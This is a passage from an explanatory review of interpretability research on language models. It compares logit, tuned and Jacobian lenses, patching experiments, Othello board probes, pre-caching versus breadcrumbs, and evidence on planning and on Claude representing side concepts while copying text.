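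Copying the quotation mark's vector changes the concept only from about layer 16, roughly where the English word starts to appear on the lens, so there is no clear range of layers in which this vector contains the concept and the lens does not show it. The match between layers is approximate, because Dumas and colleagues give no lens readings for their own prompts, which used a different set of language pairs. They also read the vector another way, by copying it into a prompt whose examples repeat a word and checking the model's output. The concept again appeared only from layer 16.

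Most of the flat early readings at the quotation mark thus occur because the answer isn't there yet. Dumas and colleagues replaced the early vector with one from a nonsense prompt that paired random words in random languages, and the model translated as well as before when the replacement was made at any layer up to 11. But when they took the replacement from a prompt with no examples, performance fell from layer 4 onwards, so the early vector does carry some information. They think it marks where the translation should go. Replacements from prompts with "@" instead of quotation marks did little harm at layers 5–11, so the marker doesn't seem to depend on the symbol. There is no reason to expect a lens to show such a marker as a word.

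The concept was available in earlier layers at the position of the word itself, where copying produced "book" in Chinese from layer 0 onwards. This is expected in the first layers, because copying there does much the same as replacing the word in the text. A logit lens at that position would probably not show the concept, because the token that follows the word is a closing quotation mark.

Dumas and colleagues then averaged the vectors for one concept over prompts in five input languages. If each vector had represented the concept in a language-specific way, averaging should have lowered the probability of the correct Chinese word. The probability rose instead, and it also rose in five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B. This result favours the explanation that the model uses a concept shared across languages over the explanation that it first translates into English, at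 least for the simple, picturable nouns in the test.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) compare lens and patch more directly, using Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. On English–French word pairs, they copied the vector above the English word from one prompt into another that had a different word, and the model translated the copied word 88% of the time. They also read the same position with the Jacobian lens, which converts a vector according to its average effect on the model's outputs. The lens ranked the word only about 200th at layer 4. At layer 12, the copied word ranked about 2,100th among the words that the copy made more probable, behind formatting tokens. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the lens missed a word the model could use because it averages over contexts and so loses words with many senses, since it did read the names of countries. The result comes from one small model and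 one prompt format.

### How far to trust a lens

The logit lens works badly in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT model, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. This is likely because the residual stream starts as that token's embedding. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also has a bias of several bits, which is far larger than an ordinary difference between models. On the same measure, the average final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

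The constant b in the tuned lens can supply the later layers' average contribution, which may be far from zero. The matrix A compensates for changes from layer to layer in the directions along which the vectors vary most. This correction helps most in the early and middle layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. At layer 6, the tuned lens ranks the correct next token first 19.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the logit lens. By layer 11, both reach 39.0%. The choice of lens can also change the layer at which a computation seems to start. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best" to "worst" in "the best of times". With the logit lens, the relevant components are legible only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows one promoting "worst" at layer 3. For similar reasons,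 *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, restricts its logit-lens readings to the last ten layers and treats them only as evidence of what can be decoded.

However, the tuned lens would have been the wrong tool for Wendler and colleagues' question. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is a Chinese word on their prompts, so it could convert an English-like vector straight into Chinese and hide the pattern they were looking for.

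A clear lens reading can also mislead about where the model uses a feature. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The Jacobian lens reads "Texas" at "Dallas" and later also at the final "is". Across 40 pairs of such questions, replacing the state's direction with another state's at the city name made Gemma answer with the new state's capital 92% of the time, while the same edit at "is" did so at most 8% of the time. The model seems to compute the capital from the state at the city's position.

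*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) describes what look like more extreme cases of unreadable content. Nadaf computed a function vector by subtracting a model's average vector on bare prompts from its average vector on prompts with worked examples, then added it to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a function vector at layer 4 produced the right capital city for up to 88% of countries. Without the addition, the capital was among the logit lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. This pattern appeared in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model.

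These cases are weaker evidence of hidden answers than they appear. The 5.6% comes from the final layer, where the logit lens is the model's own prediction, so the unsteered model wasn't about to name the capital either. The scoring also differed, since a steered answer counted if the capital appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens had to show it as the next token. The function vectors also seem to contain an instruction, such as "name the capital", since the unembedding turns them into incoherent tokens. Nadaf's tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps, but it was a restricted version that could rescale a vector's entries but not mix them. A small nonlinear probe, checked against a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, did recover the answer from unsteered runs in five of the ten cases, including the capitals.

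### Guesses that later layers overturn

A tuned lens gives a different picture of uncertainty in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied one to Wikipedia text in four models, including Llama 2 7B. In Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens in English more than 75% of the time at the first layer and about a third of the time at the final layer. Later layers changed almost 80% of these common early guesses and nearly all early guesses of rare tokens. On average, function words such as "the" became the top prediction around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them as context becomes available.

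The logit lens gives the opposite result at the same early layers, where its top-ranked token is usually not one of the thousand most common. Part of the flat early distribution in Llama 2 is therefore due to the method used to measure it.

The tuned lens's guesses need not be the model's own, either. Suppose that a layer's vector contains no information about the next token. The best the lens can do is to return one fixed distribution q for every text. If the model's final distributions on N texts are p₁, …, p_N, the q with the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from them is their mean:

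q = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

The top token of this mean is usually a very common word such as "the", so the lens would output a frequency-based guess even if the model had not computed one. Gupta and colleagues tested a related concern, that the lens's training favours common tokens. They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. This is evidence against a training artefact, though they tested only one token. It doesn't show that later layers use the early guess.

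Their patching experiment gives better evidence that the form of an answer comes before its content. They copied vectors in Pythia-6.9B from a prompt about the sentiment of a film review into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when the vectors came from early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they came from later layers. The tuned lens predicted this change well in three of the four models. It failed in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral" ranked among the top tokens for the reviews although it wasn't one of the options.

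### Where meaning is clearest

If the last layers turn a concept into a particular word, meaning may be easiest to read in earlier layers. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's vectors to represent whole texts in 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In models such as Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, the best layer outscored the last one by 2% to 16% on average, and it was often near the middle.

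Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a dip in performance in the same region. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts. On classification, retrieval and similarity tasks, performance rose at first, stalled or fell at 40–60% of the depth, and then recovered. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always the very last. They also compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared most of its words but changed the meaning. In the middle layers, the sentence's vector was often closer to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's. A linear probe for the identity of the input token also did poorly there, so these layers had not simply replaced information about wording with information about meaning.

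Both studies found that the last layer is often not the best source. Their results for the middle layers may differ partly because they used different models and tasks, since Rizwan and colleagues saw no dip in clustering or reranking. The translation experiments can't resolve this difference because patching tests what the model's own later layers can use, while both studies measure how well distances or simple classifiers work on a layer's vectors.

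Both studies also report that "entropy" falls in the middle layers, which is easy to confuse with the fall in Llama 2's lens entropy. Their prompt entropy measures how widely the internal vectors of one text spread out. Put the vectors of the text's tokens in the rows of a matrix Z, compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ, and divide each by their sum to get pᵢ. The entropy, in bits, is

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

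Four identical vectors give a single non-zero eigenvalue and an entropy of 0 bits, while four perpendicular vectors of equal length give 2 bits. Neither value depends on whether the lens returns a uniform distribution of 15 bits for each vector or predicts its next token with certainty.

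## Othello boards and features that help only later predictions

On the translation prompts, the next token reflected both the concept and the language, and the open question was when each appeared. A model can also compute features that don't affect the next token. This is hard to prove with ordinary text, because almost any property might slightly change some word's probability. Othello allows a more exact test because its rules determine which moves are legal next.

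In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes OthelloGPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 25.3 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without being given the board or the rules.

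Because the games are random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. If eight moves are legal, each gets one eighth and the entropy is 3 bits. Two boards with the same legal moves therefore have the same best prediction, even if they differ in other ways.

### Reading the board from a list of moves

Linear probes on OthelloGPT's residual stream can classify each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's with more than 99% accuracy from the end of layer four onwards, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The model also uses this internal representation of the board to predict moves. When experimenters edited the representation, for example by flipping one disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

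The first of these experiments used nonlinear probes, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might itself have computed the board. Linear probes later removed this doubt, but they worked only when researchers labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This is probably for the same reason that a linear probe could not read ab in the example of h = (a, b). Let m be +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m·t = +1. A linear probe that covers all turns can read m but not this product. The model can also predict moves without the product, since the same rule of capture applies to both players.

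Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe's score with a floor, the score that simple inputs already allow, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows. In Othello, discs never leave the board, so the move list gives the occupied squares, and the order of play gives each disc's original colour. A guess based on these facts would be wrong about every disc that has flipped an odd number of times. Flips are frequent, so such a guess should fall far short of 99% accuracy.

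### What makes a square useless for the next move

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call a feature useless for next-token prediction if at least one optimal next-token predictor does not compute it. In Othello, they test each square by flipping its disc and checking whether the set of legal moves changes. If it doesn't, they count the square as useless for that turn.

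In an invented strip of five squares, square 1 is empty, square 2 holds an opponent's disc, and squares 3 to 5 hold the current player's discs. A move at square 1 is legal because it traps the disc at square 2. Flipping the disc at square 2 would make the move illegal, so square 2 is useful for predicting the current move. Flipping the disc at square 5 would leave the move legal, so square 5 is useless for that prediction, although it may matter a few turns later.

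The strip also shows a flaw in the test. Flipping square 3 alone leaves the move legal, because the move then traps two discs instead of one, and flipping square 4 alone changes nothing. The test therefore counts all three squares as useless. But if all three held opponent's discs, the move would be illegal, so a predictor must use at least one of them. Some squares that Rofin and colleagues label useless will matter in combination like this.

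### Three routes by which training creates a feature

It isn't obvious why training would lead the model to represent a square that doesn't help it predict the next move. Rofin and colleagues look for the answer in the gradient, which gives how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. The loss is a sum of terms L_j, one for the prediction at each position j.

Consider the residual-stream vector at position i after layer k. A stop-gradient at this vector leaves its value and all predictions unchanged, but the gradient calculation treats the vector as a constant, so no correction can pass back through it. Write ∇L_j for the ordinary gradient and ∇L_j^stop for the gradient with the stop in place. The difference between them is the part of the training signal that passed through the vector. This gives three components:

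direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^stop

pre-cached = Σ (∇L_j − ∇L_j^stop), summed over all positions j other than i

shared = Σ ∇L_j^stop, summed over all positions j

The direct component favors changes to the vector that improve the prediction at its own position. The pre-cached component favors changes that improve predictions at later positions, which can read the vector through attention. Earlier positions contribute nothing because they can't attend to later ones. The shared component never passes through the vector, but it still affects the vector because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps at position 40, training builds weights that compute it there, and those weights may compute it at position 10 too.

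When we add the three components, the terms with a stop cancel and the full gradient remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text has three positions and the model a single weight, and that we place the stop at position 2:

| Position | Gradient | Gradient with the stop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 (direct) |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 (pre-cached) |
| Sum | 10 | 6 (shared) | 4 |

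### Blocking the routes in toy tasks

Rofin and colleagues tested this account by blocking routes during training. They blocked pre-caching with myopic training, in which the loss at one position can't adjust the computation at earlier ones. They blocked sharing by giving the model one set of weights for the first part of a text and another for the rest.

The first task, Majority, starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens that each repeat one of the most common tokens so far. The second, Conditioned Majority, is the same except that the later tokens repeat whatever most often followed the token "A". In both tasks the opening tokens are random, so no feature helps to predict them. The current majority and the fact that the previous token was "A" become useful only when the second part begins.

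Probes read both features worst when training had blocked both routes, and unblocking either one improved them. The accuracy of the trained models on the first token of the second part was:

| Task | Ordinary training | Sharing blocked | Pre-caching blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Majority needs only one attention step, which counts tokens. Conditioned Majority needs two, because a first layer must mark the tokens that come after "A" before a second can count them. The marks don't help prediction at the positions where they are made, so training a myopic model does little to produce them. However, when Rofin and colleagues measured the three components in the ordinary model for Conditioned Majority, they found no clear pattern. They suspect that the model had learned a shortcut.

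### The signal behind useless squares

For Othello, they trained a smaller model with six layers and fitted linear probes to its board. They then repeated the training run from the same starting point. At each step, they measured how far the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the update each moved the vector's reading along the probe's direction towards its value in the finished model. A positive total means that the component helped to build the feature. The 95% intervals were:

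| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct interval includes zero and the other two lie above it. This fits the definition, since training on the next move should not directly reinforce features for squares that don't affect that move. The total is smaller than for useful squares, and probes accordingly read useless squares less well at every layer, and the gap widens with depth. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain earlier reports that OthelloGPT's internal board is fragile where different boards allow the same moves.

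For useless squares, the shared interval is centred on 6.4 and the pre-cached interval on 1.8. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from weights that the model needs elsewhere and applies at every position, rather than from preparation for later moves. In terms of the seven explanations, a decodable useless square is at least as much a by-product as a stored resource.

These results come from one training run and cover only 16 central squares and every fourth move. The board was much harder to decode from the myopic model, in which pre-caching was blocked, even though the pre-cached component was small. The myopic model also trained unstably and never predicted moves as well as the ordinary model, which could explain why its board was harder to decode.

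An independent researcher tested a simpler rule, that a feature is decodable only if the next token requires it, and reported on a forum in 2026 that the rule had failed. The researcher published two predictions before training small transformers. The first was that a model that predicts paths through mazes would not retain the starting cell, because the next step depends only on the current cell and the goal. A probe scored 0.20 on the starting cell, compared with 0.05 for an untrained model, and this gap exceeded the limit of 0.10 set in advance.

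The second prediction, for web-server logs, was that a running count of large responses would be absent. The gap was 0.22, even after a control for position in the log. Attention can't copy this count from the input, as it might copy the starting cell, because the model has to accumulate it. Both results are evidence against the rule, but neither experiment traced the training signal, so they don't identify which route produced the features.

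### Stories without pre-caching

Language might depend on pre-caching more than Othello does. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 nats with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so blocking pre-caching raised the loss by 0.76 nats, or about 1.1 bits, per token.

Probes for parts of speech and dependency labels did about as well in myopic models as in ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, the direct component for these features was much larger than the pre-cached one. This isn't surprising, because grammatical information usually helps to predict the very next word. The exception was a feature that records how far through the original story a token lies. The models received only 64-token excerpts with random starting points, so they had to infer this position from the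 content. In the middle layers, the feature's pre-cached component was larger than its direct one.

The 1.1 bits may overstate the benefit of pre-caching. Attention at later positions reads a token through two vectors, its key and its value. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the model has computed the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the weights that produce these vectors learn only from each token's attention to itself. This removes the training signal for preparing features for later tokens, but it also removes much of the model's training in how to retrieve them.

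### Comparing the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones

Tracing the gradient requires a second training run, which is too expensive for a large model. Rofin and colleagues therefore devised a ratio, Q(w), that needs only the finished model. They erase a feature w at position i and let the model process the rest of the same text. Let d_j be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for token j with and without the erasure. Then

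Q(w) = (d_{i+2} + d_{i+3} + …) / d_{i+1}

The denominator is the effect on the next token and the numerator is the total effect on the tokens after it. Here are three invented features:

| Invented feature | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current word is "An" | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| A bracket is open | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 10 |
| A bracket is open, next token almost certain | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1,000 |

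Erasing the first feature mainly affects the next word, which should start with a vowel sound. Erasing the second mainly affects later text, where the bracket should close. The next-token distribution alone would show almost no sign of the second feature, although the model uses it. The third feature has the same effect on later tokens as the second, but its Q is a hundred times higher because it has almost no effect on the next token. A very high Q therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on later text.

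Under some simplifying assumptions, Q also approximates the ratio of the pre-cached component to the direct one. The approximation holds only near the finished model, so we can't use Q to tell which route first created the feature.

Rofin and colleagues computed Q for components that a sparse autoencoder found at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each component, they chose texts that activated it strongly, erased it where it was most active and followed the effect for ten tokens. After they dropped the components whose erasure had little effect on any prediction, 14,565 of 16,384 remained. The extremes included:

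| Component, by its automatic description | Q |
|---|---|
| Class and method definitions in code | 13,710.8 |
| Code structure and control flow | 3,308.5 |
| Colons or punctuation marks | 756.9 |
| Articles and determiners before nouns | 0.013 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |

Components related to code, mathematics or text structure were unusually common at both ends of the range of Q. The standard deviation of the logarithm of Q was 1.63 for these components, a factor of about 5 in Q, and 1.23 for the rest, a factor of about 3.4. Adding high-Q components to the residual stream made the model generate more code and punctuation, while adding low-Q components had no such clear effect.

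Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text requires more pre-caching because the model has to track a program's structure over many tokens. This makes sense for class definitions, but the result could also be an artifact of the ratio Q. Code contains many tokens that are almost certain, and erasing a feature can hardly change the prediction there. Q becomes very large if the next token is one of these, and very small if the later tokens are. Rofin and colleagues also average Q over several texts, so a single extreme value can distort the result. Nine texts with a Q of 0.5 and one with a Q of 1,000 have an average of about 100. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

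Q also has the weakness that the BERT experiments revealed in erasure: it can fail to detect that the model uses a feature if the model has a second copy of it. And a window of ten tokens misses anything that the model holds for longer, such as a concept it has been instructed to keep in mind.

### Preparation or breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed a simpler explanation than preparation for features that help later predictions. Under this explanation, which they call breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token may also be the ones that later positions need. For example, a model may represent a paragraph's topic to predict the next word, and the same representation also helps it predict later words. A probe could then decode future tokens even though the model had computed nothing specifically for them.

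Wu and colleagues introduced myopic training to tell the two explanations apart. If breadcrumbs suffice, a myopic model should do about as well as an ordinary one. They first built a task where breadcrumbs can't suffice. The model receives a random number x_n at each position, along with a switch z_n that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

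The answer at position n never depends on sin(10x_n), but up to ten later answers might. A two-layer model can compute this sine at position n, store it, and add up the stored values when the switch is on. If it doesn't store the sines in advance, it has to compute ten of them at once in its last layer.

Ordinary models learned to store the sines. Probes found sin(10x_n) at position n after the first layer, and it can't have come directly from the input, because the correlation between x_n and sin(10x_n) is almost zero. With p at 0.3, the ordinary model's scaled loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with p at 0.01, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10, although the probability that no later answer uses a given sine is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A model can evidently learn to compute a feature at every position even when it will use only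 about one in ten of the results.

Natural text gave a much weaker result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on short web texts in four ways:

| Model | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Free to serve only the next token, with earlier vectors from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Without access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats. The myopic model, which has no incentive to prepare for later positions, achieves 1.93 nats (94%) of that reduction. The third row measures how much such preparation worsens next-token prediction. Its model can devote all its computation to the next token, because a finished ordinary model supplies the earlier vectors, but its loss is only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. Both results support the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

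Myopic training therefore raised the loss by 0.12 nats here but by 0.76 on TinyStories. The experimenters used different models and texts, and they also blocked the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues stopped it one step earlier, at the vectors from which the model computes keys and values. Their version is the better test of preparation because the weights that turn these vectors into keys and values could still learn from later predictions, so their myopic model could learn to retrieve what the vectors already contained.

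They also found that the gap grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, these models started from ordinary pre-trained weights and may already have contained features prepared for later use. Part of the gap might come from having to unlearn those features.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, measured the conflict between predicting the next token and helping later predictions by giving each role its own vectors. After every input token they inserted an extra token that makes the prediction and that only the next few positions can read, while the input token's vectors remain available to all later positions. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes, from 0.042 nats with 53 million parameters to 0.068 with 1.7 billion. Some of that improvement comes from the extra computing step. A control with the same step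 but no separation did worse than the full design by 0.019 to 0.021 nats, which is a better estimate of the conflict's effect and suggests that it is real but small. The estimate is close to the 0.02 in Wu and colleagues' experiment, although the designs are so different that the match may be accidental.

### Does a decodable future token amount to a plan?

If probes could predict future tokens because of pre-caching, components with a high Q should contribute most to those predictions. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a single residual-stream vector, then measured how closely each component's direction aligned with the directions each map mainly uses. This alignment correlated negatively with Q for every map. Components that mainly affect the next token thus contributed more to predicting future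 tokens than pre-cached ones did, as the breadcrumbs explanation implies.

Rofin and colleagues call this correlation strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It supports breadcrumbs as the explanation for decodable future tokens, but it doesn't show that pre-caching is rare. A linear map that outputs one particular word favours components that promote words. A component that marks that the text is inside a class definition constrains the next fifty tokens without determining any one of them, so the map may not use it even if the model relies on it later.

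Another possibility is that the preceding text is enough to predict later events. A reader who sees an unresolved quarrel in a story, for example, can predict that a relationship will probably change. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 stories from four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They trained probes on the models' activations at the end of each event to predict whether coming events would change a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The probes did better than the base rates for at least four events ahead. But compared with the same kind of classifier trained on a separate model's embeddings of the preceding text, the probes had a reliable advantage only for the next event.

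Steering gave mixed results. Adding the direction for relationship events to one model, OLMo, raised the share of those events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Gemma had the best probe scores of the four models, but steering didn't control its stories in the same way, so high decodability was again not a reliable guide to the effect of an intervention.

How far ahead a model's vectors carry information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly the vectors a model computes before it starts to answer are related to its later decisions. On text from an artificial grammar, the relationship weakened quickly for decisions further ahead. In path-finding, it stayed strong and was sometimes stronger for later steps than for the first.

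Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future token is never enough to establish planning. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, the later numbers are predictable even if the model doesn't plan. For planning, they require an internal representation that causes a particular word to appear later and also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might meet the first condition. It probably fails the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

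In prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the coming word, "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models tested on such prompts, the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Erasing the components for the coming word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped on prompts where a model had failed.

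This satisfies both of their conditions for planning, but the feature is still useful for the next token because the coming noun determines the article. The direct component therefore rewards the model for working out "accountant" before it writes "an". A plan can arise without pre-caching when it affects the very next word. It would still be hard to see in the output, because the distribution shows the article but not which noun determined it.

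Rhymes involve longer distances. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound at the end of a couplet's first line, and the larger Qwen-3 models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely, since a model steered towards it produced it about as often after the original wording as after the new wording. The model seems to start the second line with little planning for how it will end, and to retrieve the rhyme from the first line when it gets near the end.

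This agrees with Ma and Rui's patching results for Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-27B, the exception in their tests, moves information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break at about layer 30, mostly through five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Changing only what these heads carried between the two positions switched the rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% when Ma and Rui replaced the whole vector.

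## Claude copying a sentence while thinking about something else

Training gave OthelloGPT features that it did not need to predict the next move, and a prompt can have a similar effect on a model for the length of a sentence. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the residual stream, layer by layer, at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly".

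The top word was "orange" over a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes ranked close behind. Some intermediate layers gave words for the side task itself, such as "fruit", "imagine" and "focused". The last few layers instead gave "edly", the next token of the word Claude was copying.

In another version, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the earlier layers gave "arithmetic" and "math", later layers gave "nine" and then "seven", and the last layers again switched to the copied word. In a third version, Claude had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the middle layers gave "forty", with 39, 41 and 43 also present.

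Copying makes the next token easy to predict, so next-token entropy at "ook" should be close to zero, whereas it was high after the *carne* sentence. The output can fail to show a feature that a probe can read whether entropy is low or high.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these middle-layer contents to the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness describes in the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues find the comparison fruitful but treat it with caution.

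### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The readings come from the Jacobian lens, which scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly a middle-layer vector would, on average, push the model to produce that token now or later. The derivation has four steps:

1. Add a small vector δ to the residual stream at some layer and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last-layer vector at position t and, through attention, at later positions.
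2. If δ is small, the last-layer vector at position t′ changes by about D(t,t′)·δ. Here D(t,t′) is the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th entry of the last-layer vector for each unit of change in the j-th entry of the middle-layer vector.
3. Average these matrices over all positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix J for each layer.
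4. Multiply the middle-layer vector by J, then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

Jacobian lens(h) = U · norm(J h)

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this becomes the logit lens. The logit lens therefore assumes that a direction means the same in a middle layer as in the last one. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues computed the derivatives up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

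An invented model with three entries in its residual stream shows what the averaging does. The second entry sets the logit of "orange", the third sets the logit of "edly", and the unembedding ignores the first. In one text out of five, a question about fruit follows, and attention adds the first entry to the "orange" entry at the next position. In the other texts the first entry has no effect. The third entry affects only its own position. Averaged over the two positions, the effects are:

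first entry on "orange" = (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1

third entry on "edly" = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

For the vector (10, 0, 1), ignoring normalisation, the logit lens scores "orange" 0 and "edly" 1. The Jacobian lens scores "orange" 10 × 0.1 = 1 and "edly" 0.5, so it ranks "orange" first. A Jacobian from a single copying text would have missed "orange", because nothing in that text makes that word relevant.

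Each row of the matrix U·J is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call this direction the token's lens vector. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its lens vector with h, so the lens works like a ready-made linear probe for every token in the vocabulary.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens also multiplies the vector by a matrix, but training chooses that matrix to match the model's final prediction. On one question, Claude had to identify the planet Mars before it could give the planet's colour. The Jacobian lens read "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers went on. The tuned lens read "red" from layer 38 onwards, and the logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. (Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's real depth.)

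Suppose an entry m is 1 in texts about Mars and 0 in all others, and a later layer adds 1 to the logit of "red" whenever m is above 0.5. The best linear prediction of this addition is m itself, so a tuned lens converts Mars into "red" before the model does. The derivative of the addition with respect to m is zero at both 0 and 1, because a tiny change from either value doesn't cross the threshold. The Jacobian lens therefore doesn't make this conversion and still shows Mars. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives essentially this explanation in the external commentary, saying that an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger the further processing that a regression would capture.

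Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an unspoken intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps best in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing in the two sets where they read the vector at a full stop or a line break. The text after these positions has little to do with the intermediate step.

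They also found that, in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens gives nearly the same readings as the logit lens once its constant b is removed. We would expect this if the tuned lens returned the single average distribution derived earlier.

The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching Claude's actual next-token distribution in most layers, so anyone who judged it by that measure would reject it.

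### How much the instruction matters

When the prompt didn't mention the target, the target almost never reached the top of the lens while Claude copied the sentence. When Claude was told to think about the target, it did so in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. However, just naming the target in the prompt worked almost as well for the fruit and arithmetic tasks, so much of the effect may be priming. Telling the model that the topic was irrelevant brought the rate well below the level for just naming it, while telling it not to think about the topic hardly lowered the rate. Instructions do have some control over what the model represents while copying, but the clearest evidence is that they can reduce how often the target appears.

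Side tasks can also interfere with each other. When Claude had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, fruit words appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". At tokens where one task appeared among the lens's top ten words, the other also appeared only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired separate prompts. The answer ranked near the top somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the arithmetic was the only side task. Two plain concepts, such as fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same tokens about as often as in the control.

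Copying the sentence correctly doesn't depend on the concept Claude is thinking about, so the evidence that Claude uses that concept comes from prompts where the answer depends on it.

### Swapping the part that the lens can read

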